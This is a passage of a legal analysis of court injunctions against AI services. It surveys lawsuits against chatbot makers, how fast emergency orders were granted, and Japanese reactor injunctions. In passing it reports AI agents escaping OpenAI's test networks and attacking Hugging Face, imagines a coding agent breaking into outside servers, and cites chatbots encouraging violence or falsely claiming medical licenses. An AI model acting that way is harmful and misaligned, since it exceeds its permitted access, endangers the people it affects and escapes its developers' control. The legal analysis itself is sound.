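| *Winter* | Repeated escapes, proof that the weakness remains, and a likely harm that money cannot repair | Evidence that the catastrophe will probably happen before the case ends |
| California's weighing of harms | Sworn evidence of a realistic prospect of another attack | A strong legal claim and evidence of how the catastrophe would happen; no settled minimum probability |
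| Posner's formula | The rate and cost of attacks, compared with the cost of securing the tests | A well-supported estimate of how much risk the order would remove |
| *Wilsonville* majority | Expert evidence that another harmful escape is highly probable | Expert evidence that the catastrophe is highly probable |
| Ryan's concurrence | Less severe harm, so a high probability | Credible evidence of a serious danger, even if the probability is well below half |

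California could plausibly meet every test in the middle column if OpenAI's documents show that the weaknesses remain. An order to secure the test networks would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe that begins with an escape, so the state would not have to prove how large that chance is.

The nonprofits need the right-hand column, because a freeze on more capable models goes well beyond what is needed to stop the known attacks. Their case would be stronger with a test by an independent evaluator showing that a particular model can escape a secured network and help someone make a weapon capable of killing large numbers of people, together with proof that its developer intends to continue without fixing the problem. Another survey of expert opinion would add little. The test and proof might be enough under Ryan's approach, but under *Winter* the nonprofits would still have to show that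 someone was likely to use the weapon, or that the model was likely to cause a comparable disaster by itself.

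## Requests since 2023 to take chatbots off the market

As of December 5, 2026, no court had stopped the release of a general-purpose chatbot on safety grounds, as far as published rulings and press reports show. The first notable request to take one off the market came in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model that then powered the paid version of ChatGPT. Very few people who have made such requests since then have sought urgent action.

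| Request | Order sought | Emergency motion | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, March 2023 | No new commercial GPT releases until safeguards exist | Not a court case | An investigation, but no halt |
| *P.M. v. OpenAI*, June 2023 | A temporary freeze on commercial access and development | None reported | Plaintiffs dropped the suit |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | Content filters, warnings and limits on using minors' data | None reported | Settlement |
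| *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, December 2024 | Service offline until the company cures its defects | None reported | Settlement |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Age checks, parental controls and outside audits | None reported | No order reported |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies, January 2026 | A permanent injunction | None reported | No order reported |
| Tumbler Ridge suits, April and September 2026 | Mainly damages | None reported | No order reported |
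| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, May 2026 | No chatbots posing as licensed doctors | Preliminary injunction | No ruling reported |

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate OpenAI and "enjoin further commercial releases of GPT-4" (*In the Matter of OpenAI*, 2023). The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. According to CAIDP's press release, the suspension would last until OpenAI complied with the FTC's guidance on AI products. At the same time, civil society groups in Europe called on regulators there to act (Meyer, *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, 2023).

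The FTC had said that the use of AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound," and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 met none of these standards. This was a weak basis for suspending one product. Nobody could fully explain the output of any large language model in 2023, so applying the "explainable" standard strictly would have meant suspending OpenAI's competitors too. The guidance was also only advice, so to win in court, the FTC would have had to show that OpenAI was deceiving or unfairly injuring consumers.

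To take a product off the market, the FTC has to ask a federal judge for an injunction or go through its own administrative proceedings, which are usually slow. CAIDP had no right to an answer to its request. The press reported in July 2023 that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI, as CAIDP wanted. The FTC has not publicly sought the halt that CAIDP also wanted, and OpenAI has released many more capable models since. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT taken offline there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, but it acted mainly on privacy grounds and without going to court.

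### The class action that asked for a freeze

On June 28, 2023, a group of internet users sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in California. They said OpenAI had trained its models on the personal information of hundreds of millions of people without consent. They asked the court to temporarily freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and further development of them, according to Xie and Poritz (2023). The freeze would have lasted until OpenAI adopted a list of safeguards, including an independent council to approve uses of the products in advance.

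The "temporary freeze" requested in *P.M. v. OpenAI* went further in one way than the freeze that four nonprofits requested in November 2026, which would leave existing models in use. But the plaintiffs listed it in their complaint among the things they wanted from the lawsuit as a whole. That was not a request for a temporary restraining order, and they would have needed a separate motion to get the freeze before trial. They dropped the suit less than three months after filing it, according to Law360's *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al*.

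The plaintiffs' legal claims also did not match the danger they described. The complaint warned that AI could "decide to eliminate the species," but a company can remedy the misuse of personal data by deleting the data or paying for it. Proving a privacy violation would not have shown that ChatGPT was dangerous.

Judge Vince Chhabria was impatient with a similar mixture in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, another consumer privacy suit, in May 2024. *Microsoft, OpenAI Beat Overstuffed Privacy Suit, For Now* (Konnath, 2024) reports that he dismissed the complaint, calling it "excessive" and full of distracting allegations, but left open the possibility of a new one. A news report carried by ciplawyer.cn (2024) quotes him as saying that AI might well raise grave concerns, but that the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting." Chhabria objected to how the lawyers had written the complaint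 and did not rule on whether a judge could ever halt a chatbot. His reaction still suggests that a plaintiff who wants a halt should be able to show which legal wrong the halt would correct.

### The families who sued Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbot characters, many of them created by other users. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) combines claims for wrongful death and negligence with a request for an injunction. The injunction she sought would have changed how the company filtered harmful content, warned parents and used minors' data, without closing the service to adults.

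In December 2024, two Texas families represented by the same lawyers asked for Character.AI to be "taken offline and not returned" until the defendants show that they have cured its defects (*A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2024). According to their complaint, the chatbot had told J.F., a 17-year-old boy, that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his time online. The other child, B.R., was 11.

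This is the clearest request to take a chatbot off the market in any private injury suit. The company would have had to prove the service was safe before reopening it. Adults would have lost access too, unless the company found a reliable way to tell who was a minor. The order would also have covered any other product trained on data that Character.AI had taken from its users.

The families weakened this request by also arguing that the company could have made a safer chatbot at little or no extra cost. That argument helps prove a design defect, because a plaintiff in a product case often has to show that a better design was available. But if inexpensive filters would solve the problem, a judge has an obvious reason to order the filters and leave the service running.

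Under one of their claims, the families listed other remedies in order of severity, from an account of how the company had collected minors' data to "algorithmic disgorgement," which means deleting models built with improperly obtained data. Deletion could hurt a company more than a pause, since the company would have to train new models before offering the same service again.

The plaintiffs described the harm as "ongoing and imminent," but the complaint's list of requested orders did not include a preliminary injunction. The case was still pending in September 2025, when J.F.'s mother testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). She said the company had forced her family into arbitration, a private alternative to a trial.

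On January 7, 2026, Law360 reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Google was sued because it had allegedly helped develop the technology. The settlements covered both *Garcia* and *A.F.*, so no judge decided whether the service should go offline. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* had only let that case proceed.

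### Raine and the Tumbler Ridge suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that the chatbot made Adam psychologically dependent on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The Raines asked for damages and for an order requiring age verification, parental controls, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and an automatic end to any conversation about self-harm.

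That order would have left ChatGPT available. A judge could check fairly easily whether the system ended such conversations, but the rule might also cut off a person in crisis who was talking to nobody else. Decisions like this are hard even when nobody wants to close the service, and a judge would need evidence from clinicians to make them well.

The Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI arose from a shooting in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning." The victims allege that a safety team then urged the company to tell the police and that its leaders refused. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter opened another.

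Edelson PC filed seven suits in April, with claims for negligence, wrongful death, product liability, aiding and abetting, and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Thirty more plaintiffs sued on September 2, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They added an allegation that Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of public relations and policy, or someone under him, had overruled the safety team. OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved and says that public relations and politics play no part in such decisions. Sam Altman had already apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

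A judge could issue an injunction under the UCL claim. If the allegations are true, the most fitting order would require OpenAI to report credible threats to the police and to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Taking ChatGPT offline would have little to do with the failure the victims describe, because they say the monitoring system worked and executives ignored the result. But under a reporting order, OpenAI would probably also send the police the private conversations of some people who were never going to hurt anyone.

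### Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at O'Melveny. The state says that Character.AI's age checks and content filters are easy to bypass. It cites a child who expressed an intention to commit suicide about 50 times without the service alerting her parents. Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the disputed practices. The article mentions no request for an order before trial.

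Pennsylvania is seeking a preliminary injunction to stop Character Technologies from presenting its chatbots as licensed medical professionals, according to Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. When the investigator described feeling sad and empty, Emilie offered an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), filed on May 1, says users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

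The state had advantages that the families lacked. The Medical Practice Act forbids practicing medicine without a license and lets courts enjoin it without proof that anyone was injured. Pennsylvania courts also treat a statutory violation as irreparable harm in itself. The main evidence was a short conversation that any judge could read. The request was also narrow, since Character.AI could keep every character that did not claim to be a doctor.

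Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, as Dechert reports. The company has a reasonable point about users who enjoy role-play, but a disclaimer is less convincing when a character, asked directly, says it has a license. Users have also created more than 18 million characters, so the company would need an automated way to find the ones that falsely claim to be doctors. Seven months after Pennsylvania sued, there was still no reported ruling on its request, or on Florida's much broader motion against OpenAI.

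### What Character.AI changed without a court order

Michigan Public (2024) reported that after Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directed some users to a suicide prevention hotline. The families in *A.F.* called the company's safety features "illusory and ineffective." In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats and introduce a system to estimate users' ages.

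This gave the families much of what they had asked for, at least on paper, within eleven months of their suit. It is hard to say how much the suits contributed, because officials were also putting pressure on AI companies. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots and children. The FTC opened an inquiry in September, and in October senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

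A company can undo a change that no court has ordered. In October 2026, after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The private settlements had evidently not solved this problem. Meta's settlement with the states in August, however, included limits on teenagers' use that a court can enforce.

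The company then put the platform up for auction. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice objected that the sale would include conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the judge let the bidding go ahead but made the company reveal who was behind one bidder, the newly formed Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

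Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and plans to keep the service running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. That protects the data of children the company has identified, but not of those who lied about their age, and it alone would not stop the buyer from admitting new minors later. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. The states could ask the judge to approve the sale only if the buyer promises to keep the limits on minors, which would make those voluntary limits enforceable.

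The sale also complicates the states' suits. A bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue to seek an injunction that protects public safety. But once the sale closes, Character Technologies will no longer run the chatbot, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania will probably have to add the buyer to their cases.

### Why so few plaintiffs ask for an emergency halt

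Most people who sue have already been harmed. Closing a chatbot cannot undo that, but money can help pay for an injured child's care. In federal court, the *Lyons* decision on police chokeholds also makes an order harder to get, because it requires plaintiffs to show a real threat of future harm to themselves. The families in *A.F.* could partly answer this because they said the company was still using their children's data to improve its models.

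Fee arrangements also give lawyers a reason to avoid emergency motions. Edelson PC's clients pay nothing unless they win, and a firm working on those terms normally takes its fee from the money it recovers. An emergency motion is expensive to prepare and brings in no damages. California courts can make a losing defendant pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins an important public benefit, but the firm has to pay for the work first and may lose.

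An early motion, made without the company's internal documents, can also damage a good case. If the judge refuses the order because the claim looks weak, the company can use the ruling in settlement talks. If the judge grants the order, the family may have to post a bond it can hardly afford.

A request for design changes avoids some of these problems. It affects fewer unharmed users, raises fewer objections about free speech and is easier to grant for a judge who is unsure about the evidence. It also fits the usual theory of these cases, that the company built the chatbot badly. The families in *A.F.* asked for both kinds of order, so their lawyers evidently saw no harm in including a shutdown among the final remedies, though asking for one in the first weeks would have been much riskier.

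Delay is another obstacle to an emergency order. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge for an emergency order against a Minnesota law on apps that create fake nude images. Judge Donovan Frank refused, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. The delay "suggests that harm is not immediate," Frank wrote, as quoted on Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page. The Raines sued more than four months after their son's death, and Garcia nearly eight months after her son's. A judge might be more forgiving of a grieving family than Frank was of xAI, because a family needs time to find the conversations and hire a lawyer. The family could also argue that other children are still in danger, but a state is better placed to make that argument.

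## How fast courts have restrained AI services already in use

A court can restrain an AI company within days when a plaintiff asks for urgent action. The fastest known order took four days, although it covered only one person's ChatGPT account. The table lists the main requests since 2023, on any legal ground, starting with the quickest ruling.

| Case | Filed | First ruling | Appeal or stay | Compliance |
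|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. OpenAI*, over one user's account | April 9, 2026 | TRO on April 13 (4 days) | None reported | Account already suspended; chat logs due April 17 |
| *X.AI v. Ellison*, over a Minnesota law on fake nude images | July 27, 2026 | TRO refused on July 31 (4 days) | xAI appealed on September 4 | No order to obey |
| *IYO v. IO Products*, over OpenAI's "IO" name for devices | June 9, 2025 | TRO on June 20 (11 days) | Upheld on December 3 | Judge rejected a contempt motion |
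| *Anthropic v. Department of War*, over a government blacklisting | March 9, 2026 | Preliminary injunction on March 26 (17 days) | Seven-day stay; appeal pending in October | Government report due April 6 |
| *Baron App v. OpenAI*, over the "Cameo" feature in Sora | Late October 2025 | TRO on November 21 (over 3 weeks) | None reported | Name still in the app three days later |
| *Offlimits v. X.AI*, over Grok's sexualized images | February 19, 2026 | Interim order on March 26 (35 days) | None reported | None reported |
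| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, over a shopping agent | November 4, 2025 | Preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026 (125 days) | Stayed on March 16; vacated on August 4 | Never took effect |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, over training on song lyrics | October 18, 2023 | Preliminary injunction refused on March 25, 2025 (17 months) | No order to stay | No order to obey |

The table makes courts look faster than they are because it omits requests that no judge has decided. Florida's motion against OpenAI was still pending on December 5, 68 days after Stan reported it on September 28, 2026, and Pennsylvania's request against Character.AI had been pending even longer.

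### One ChatGPT account

A woman identified in court papers as Jane Doe said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. In January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included making bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but released him on April 8 because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court the next day. On Monday, April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6.

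Kahn had little evidence to read, and much of it came from OpenAI. According to Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), OpenAI's safety systems had flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025. The company banned the man and rejected his appeal, then reversed its decision a day later and apologized to him. In November it told Doe that her complaint about him was "extremely serious and troubling," but she heard nothing more.

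The order also required almost nothing new of OpenAI. The company said it had suspended the account on April 8, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), so Kahn only had to keep the suspension in place. He also gave OpenAI four days to hand over the man's chat logs. A similar order could be very useful to California, which is suing in the same court.

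The court moved so quickly that the man had no chance to speak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) argues that this raises serious First Amendment concerns. OpenAI had made a similar point in court, citing a 2017 U.S. Supreme Court decision that struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media.

Lawyers can also misread evidence when they have only a day or two to prepare it. Doe's lawyers cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans. The blog's author, Eugene Volokh, thought it was more likely about the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea can suffocate a fetus.

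### The "Cameo" and "IO" names

Cameo, which sells personalized videos by celebrities, sued OpenAI over a feature of the Sora video app, also called "cameo," that puts a real person's likeness into AI-generated videos. Judge Eumi Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) that covers obvious workarounds. It forbids OpenAI to use "Cameo," or similar names such as "Kameo," for any feature of Sora or its successors "however named."

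The temporary restraining order (TRO) took effect immediately on a Friday, but OpenAI's app still used the name "cameo" the following Monday, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI learned the hard way that Cameo trademarked the word 'cameo'* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Lee extended the TRO by 45 days in December because she needed more time. She granted a preliminary injunction in February. The usual 14-day limit on federal TROs applies mainly to orders issued without notice, and OpenAI had already taken part in a hearing.

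IYO, which is developing an AI device worn in the ear, got a TRO even faster over OpenAI's use of "IO" for its planned hardware. Neither order restricted what an AI system could do, and OpenAI could comply by choosing another name. Trademark owners also have a legal advantage, because federal law presumes irreparable harm once they show that they will probably win. Someone suing in federal court over an AI danger gets no such presumption. In California's courts, the Attorney General may be able to use the similar one from *IT Corp.*

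OpenAI later said it had decided not to use "IO" and that IYO therefore did not need a longer order. Judge Trina Thompson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted one anyway. She explained in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that a company that stops voluntarily must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. OpenAI had not answered questions about another company's applications for very similar trademarks.

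If OpenAI relies on its safeguards since July in the same way, a San Francisco judge would not have to follow the federal test but would still ask whether the conduct was likely to recur.

### Two requests that failed

Eight months before the Cameo order, Judge Lee had refused to restrain Anthropic. Music publishers led by Concord wanted to stop the company from training new Claude models on song lyrics whose copyrights they owned. Lee found that they had not shown irreparable harm. The list of songs was also large and still growing, so Anthropic could not tell exactly what the order would have forbidden. While the request was pending, the company agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics.

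Amazon had a better-defined target, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops on Amazon for its users. It asked for an injunction the day it sued. Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site but gave Perplexity seven days to seek a stay. The Ninth Circuit granted one the day before the order would have taken effect, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports. The appeals court vacated the order in August, nine months after Amazon's request, so it never took effect.

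The federal computer fraud statute forbids unauthorized "access." The claim failed because the Ninth Circuit held that the customer accessed Amazon's computers and the assistant was only the customer's tool, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

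A developer could cite this decision if agents working for its customers broke into other people's servers. It would help OpenAI less with the July attack, because no customer had directed those agents. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which includes nuisance.

### The Dutch order against Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, asked a court in Amsterdam to stop xAI's chatbot Grok from undressing real people in pictures without their consent. Dutch law let it sue in the public interest without naming a victim. xAI's lawyers said Grok could no longer make such images after the company's improvements in January. On March 9, three days before the hearing, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man and received a video of him undressing. From that video, the judge could see that Grok's safeguards were unreliable without understanding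 how Grok works.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) forbids xAI from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from generating child sexual abuse images there. It also bars the social network X from offering Grok while Grok is in breach, which makes it the closest of these orders to a shutdown.

xAI told the court that it could not technically guarantee 100 percent compliance. The judge still imposed a penalty of €100,000 for each day of violation, up to €10 million for each of three companies. That puts the risk of imperfect safeguards on the developer, which seems fair when the feature has little value that would justify the harm. But a company that never complied would reach its cap after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to return to court.

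### Developers as plaintiffs

AI companies can also get orders quickly. Anthropic sued ten days after the federal government told its agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin held a conference with the lawyers the next day and granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after the suit began. Anthropic had an easier task than someone trying to stop a future disaster, because the government had already acted in writing and Lin could put things back as they were. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) did not require the military to use Claude.

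An early court victory may not last. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation in a parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

xAI got an equally quick refusal in Minnesota, two days after it asked for TRO. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that Judge Frank refused a preliminary injunction in September, again mainly because of xAI's delay, and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm.

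### What the successful requests share

The plaintiffs who won named something specific, such as a product name, an account or an image function. They mostly relied on legal rights that courts already recognized, and they asked for steps that the defendants could take almost immediately. Amazon lost its order because the legal right it claimed was doubtful, and the music publishers failed partly because their request was too vague.

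Doe's legal claim was less settled than a trademark claim, since few courts have decided what a chatbot company owes a user's victims. But California courts also weigh the harm to each side, and this favored her because locking one account, unlike withdrawing a model, does very little damage to OpenAI.

### An emergency order against a model in wide use

Suppose an AI coding agent with millions of users starts breaking into outside servers while working on their projects, and California's Attorney General asks the San Francisco Superior Court for a temporary restraining order. The state would normally have to notify the developer by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, so a judge could hear the request on Tuesday if the state gave notice on Monday morning.

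The state would need sworn statements from people with direct knowledge. Engineers at the hacked companies could describe the intrusions, though they might not know which AI system was responsible. An independent evaluator could try to reproduce the behavior, much as Offlimits did with Grok. If the developer said it had fixed the problem, the state's best reply would be a new test just before the hearing.

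A court could forbid the developer to let the named agent, or any later version, connect to outside computers except those on an approved list. Engineers could comply by changing network settings, without having to predict what the agent will try. An order that instead prohibited "unsafe" agents would be too vague to enforce. In the Perplexity case, Chesney also defined "AI agents," ordered the company to inform its staff and required a sworn statement of compliance, all of which would be useful here. The state should also send the order to cloud companies that offer the agent, because an injunction can bind those who knowingly help a defendant disobey.

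#### Whether the order can apply nationwide

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue "universal" injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. An order may go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

This matters much less in a suit against an AI company. *CASA* limits whom a judge may set out to protect, but does not set geographic limits on what a defendant must do. In the court's example from nuisance law, one person sues a neighbor over loud music, and the judge can order the neighbor to turn it down even though everyone else nearby benefits too. An unsecured test network is similar, because OpenAI cannot secure it for only one plaintiff.

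*CASA* could matter more for a chatbot in federal court, because a judge might protect one user by changing only that user's account, as Kahn did for Doe's ex-boyfriend. State courts do not have to follow *CASA*, because it interprets a federal statute about federal courts.

Other laws can still limit an order's reach. The Cameo order covers only American commerce because it rests on American trademark law. The Dutch order protects only people living in the Netherlands from having Grok undress them in pictures, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it works worldwide. Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives, so to comply, xAI must either disable the function everywhere or start checking. A developer that could not tell whose server its agent was about to enter would have the same problem.

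#### Users who depend on the model

Cutting the agent off from most outside computers would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. A hospital might be using it to repair a records system, and a security firm might need it to stop an attack. Anthropic's customers raised similar concerns when the company withdrew two models in June 2026.

The judge could allow an earlier version of the agent to stay in service if tests showed that it did not break into servers. The judge could also exempt hospitals for a few days, or order the developer to add the hospitals' systems to the approved list first. Every exemption leaves some danger in place, so the developer should have to explain why the customer cannot switch to another tool. A narrower order also helps the state respond when the developer describes the harm to its customers.

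#### Bond, contempt and stays

The state would not have to post a bond. A private plaintiff might, but asking for a narrow order can keep the amount down. Perplexity wanted Amazon to post $1 billion, based on Perplexity's market value. Judge Chesney required no bond, partly because the order did not threaten Perplexity's entire value, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Judge Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100. A nonprofit that sought to halt all work on new models could expect the defendant to demand a much larger bond.

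Punishing disobedience can take longer than getting the order. IYO asked for OpenAI to be held in contempt three weeks after the TRO, but the judge did not hear the request until two months later, and then denied it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for intentionally violating an injunction is at most $6,000 per violation, counted daily if the conduct continues. That is a small fraction of the Dutch penalty and would do little to deter a large developer. Jail is a more serious threat, since a California judge can imprison people who refuse to do what an order requires, if they are able to do it, until they comply.

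The developer would immediately ask a higher court for a stay. In the Perplexity case, a stay canceled the practical effect of an order that had taken four months to get. Because an appeal in California automatically suspends an injunction that requires action, the state would do better to forbid the agent's outside connections than to order the developer to build a new security system. Higher courts look at an order's effect as well as its wording, so the restriction would have to be a prohibition in practice.

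### Incidents that end before a hearing

Even an order issued in four days, as in *Doe*, would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days. For much of that time, nobody could have asked a judge for an order, because OpenAI did not yet know it had lost control. Whatever the courts do, developers need monitoring and automatic shutdowns for the first hours of an incident.

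Grok's image feature ran for much longer but did much of its damage early. xAI introduced it on December 29, 2025, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualized images in its first 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam order came 87 days after the launch, when xAI had already restricted the feature. The order could protect future victims but not recall images that people had already copied. A court would have the same difficulty if an AI agent published stolen medical records or a developer publicly released a dangerous model's weights.

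A TRO is more useful against a danger that will continue or recur. It could keep a faulty agent disconnected while engineers repair it, or stop a developer from restoring a banned user's account. It could also delay a release if the plaintiff learned of the date and the danger in time.

A request as fast as Doe's could have reached a judge during OpenAI's six-day pause in training in September 2026, and a TRO could have extended the pause by a few weeks. But California had only just served its subpoena when training resumed, and it probably did not yet have the sworn evidence it needed. It could more realistically have started by asking the judge to order OpenAI to preserve its agents' logs and hand them over within days. That would not have interrupted any customer's service, and the logs could have helped the state seek a stronger order before another attack.

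## What happened when Japanese courts stopped nuclear reactors

The Japanese reactor cases are the fullest record of judges stopping a licensed technology before it caused harm. Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japanese judges have issued four emergency orders forbidding power companies to run reactors that the national regulator had found to meet its standards. Later rulings lifted all four orders. Residents also won four ordinary lawsuits over reactors, but appeal courts have so far overturned two of those judgments.

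On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors then melted down. The government later created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which issued stricter standards in 2013 and must approve each reactor before it restarts. Many residents did not trust that approval. By 2020 about 30 suits against reactors were under way, according to Argus' *Tokyo defends nuclear programme with court order appeal*.

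### The provisional disposition

The four emergency orders were provisional dispositions, the Japanese counterpart of a preliminary injunction. Residents ask for one based on their personal rights, which protect life and health. Because each resident sues over a danger to their own life, they don't have to show the special injury that a private plaintiff usually must show under American nuisance law.

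Under Japanese Law Translation's *Civil Provisional Remedies Act* (1989), a case proceeds as follows:

1. The residents make a prima facie showing of their right and of the need for an order, which normally takes less evidence than proof at trial.
2. They show that the order is necessary to avoid "substantial loss or imminent danger."
3. The judges hear the company, unless a hearing would defeat the purpose of the order.
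4. The judges decide whether the residents must deposit security.
5. If the judges grant the order, the company must obey it immediately.
6. The company can file an objection with the same court.

In practice, a company can keep running its plant until the Supreme Court confirms an ordinary judgment against it, so opponents of nuclear power prefer provisional dispositions, according to JAIF, the industry's association. A different judge hears the company's objection to a provisional disposition, and JAIF put the usual wait at a few months to half a year. To have the order suspended in the meantime, the company must show clear grounds for setting it aside and a loss that money could not compensate. By comparison, Perplexity got its stay in California within a week.

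The lower standard of proof has helped residents less than the Act suggests. In November 2025 the Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court refused to stop the Mihama 3 reactor, in a decision published by Courts of Japan. The judges required proof close to the standard used at trial, because the residents were seeking everything they could win at trial, without depositing any security.

### The Ikata test

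In 1992 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by residents who wanted to cancel the government's permit for a reactor at Ikata, on the island of Shikoku. Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992) directs judges to review the government's safety assessment instead of making their own. They ask two questions in light of current science:

- Were the standards that the government's experts applied unreasonable?
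- Did the experts make errors or omissions too serious to overlook when they found that the reactor met those standards?

If the answer to either question is yes, and the government relied on the flawed work, the permit is illegal.

In principle, the residents have to prove that the government's safety standards or review were flawed. But the government holds all the documents from the review, so it must first show, with evidence, that its standards and review were reasonable. If it does not, the court presumes that they were unreasonable.

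The 1992 case was against the government, but residents who want a provisional disposition sue the power company. Judges disagree about whether the company takes on the government's burden. The Kanazawa judges held that it does not, because the company neither wrote the standards nor carried out the review, and because residents can now obtain documents more easily than in 1992. But they also wrote that a court may infer a danger if the company fails to show that the standards and the review were reasonable. They then said residents must show a danger regardless of what the company proves, which leaves it unclear how much the inference helps residents.

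### Four orders against two plants

| Court and date | Reactors | Main reason | Lifted | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui District Court, April 14, 2015 | Takahama 3 and 4 | Regulator's method underestimates earthquakes | December 24, 2015 | 254 |
| Otsu District Court, March 9, 2016 | Takahama 3 and 4 | Company had not adequately shown that the reactors were safe | March 28, 2017 | 384 |
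| Hiroshima High Court, December 13, 2017 | Ikata 3 | Volcanic eruption | September 25, 2018 | 286 |
| Hiroshima High Court, January 17, 2020 | Ikata 3 | Nearby fault and volcanic eruption | March 18, 2021 | 426 |

#### Takahama

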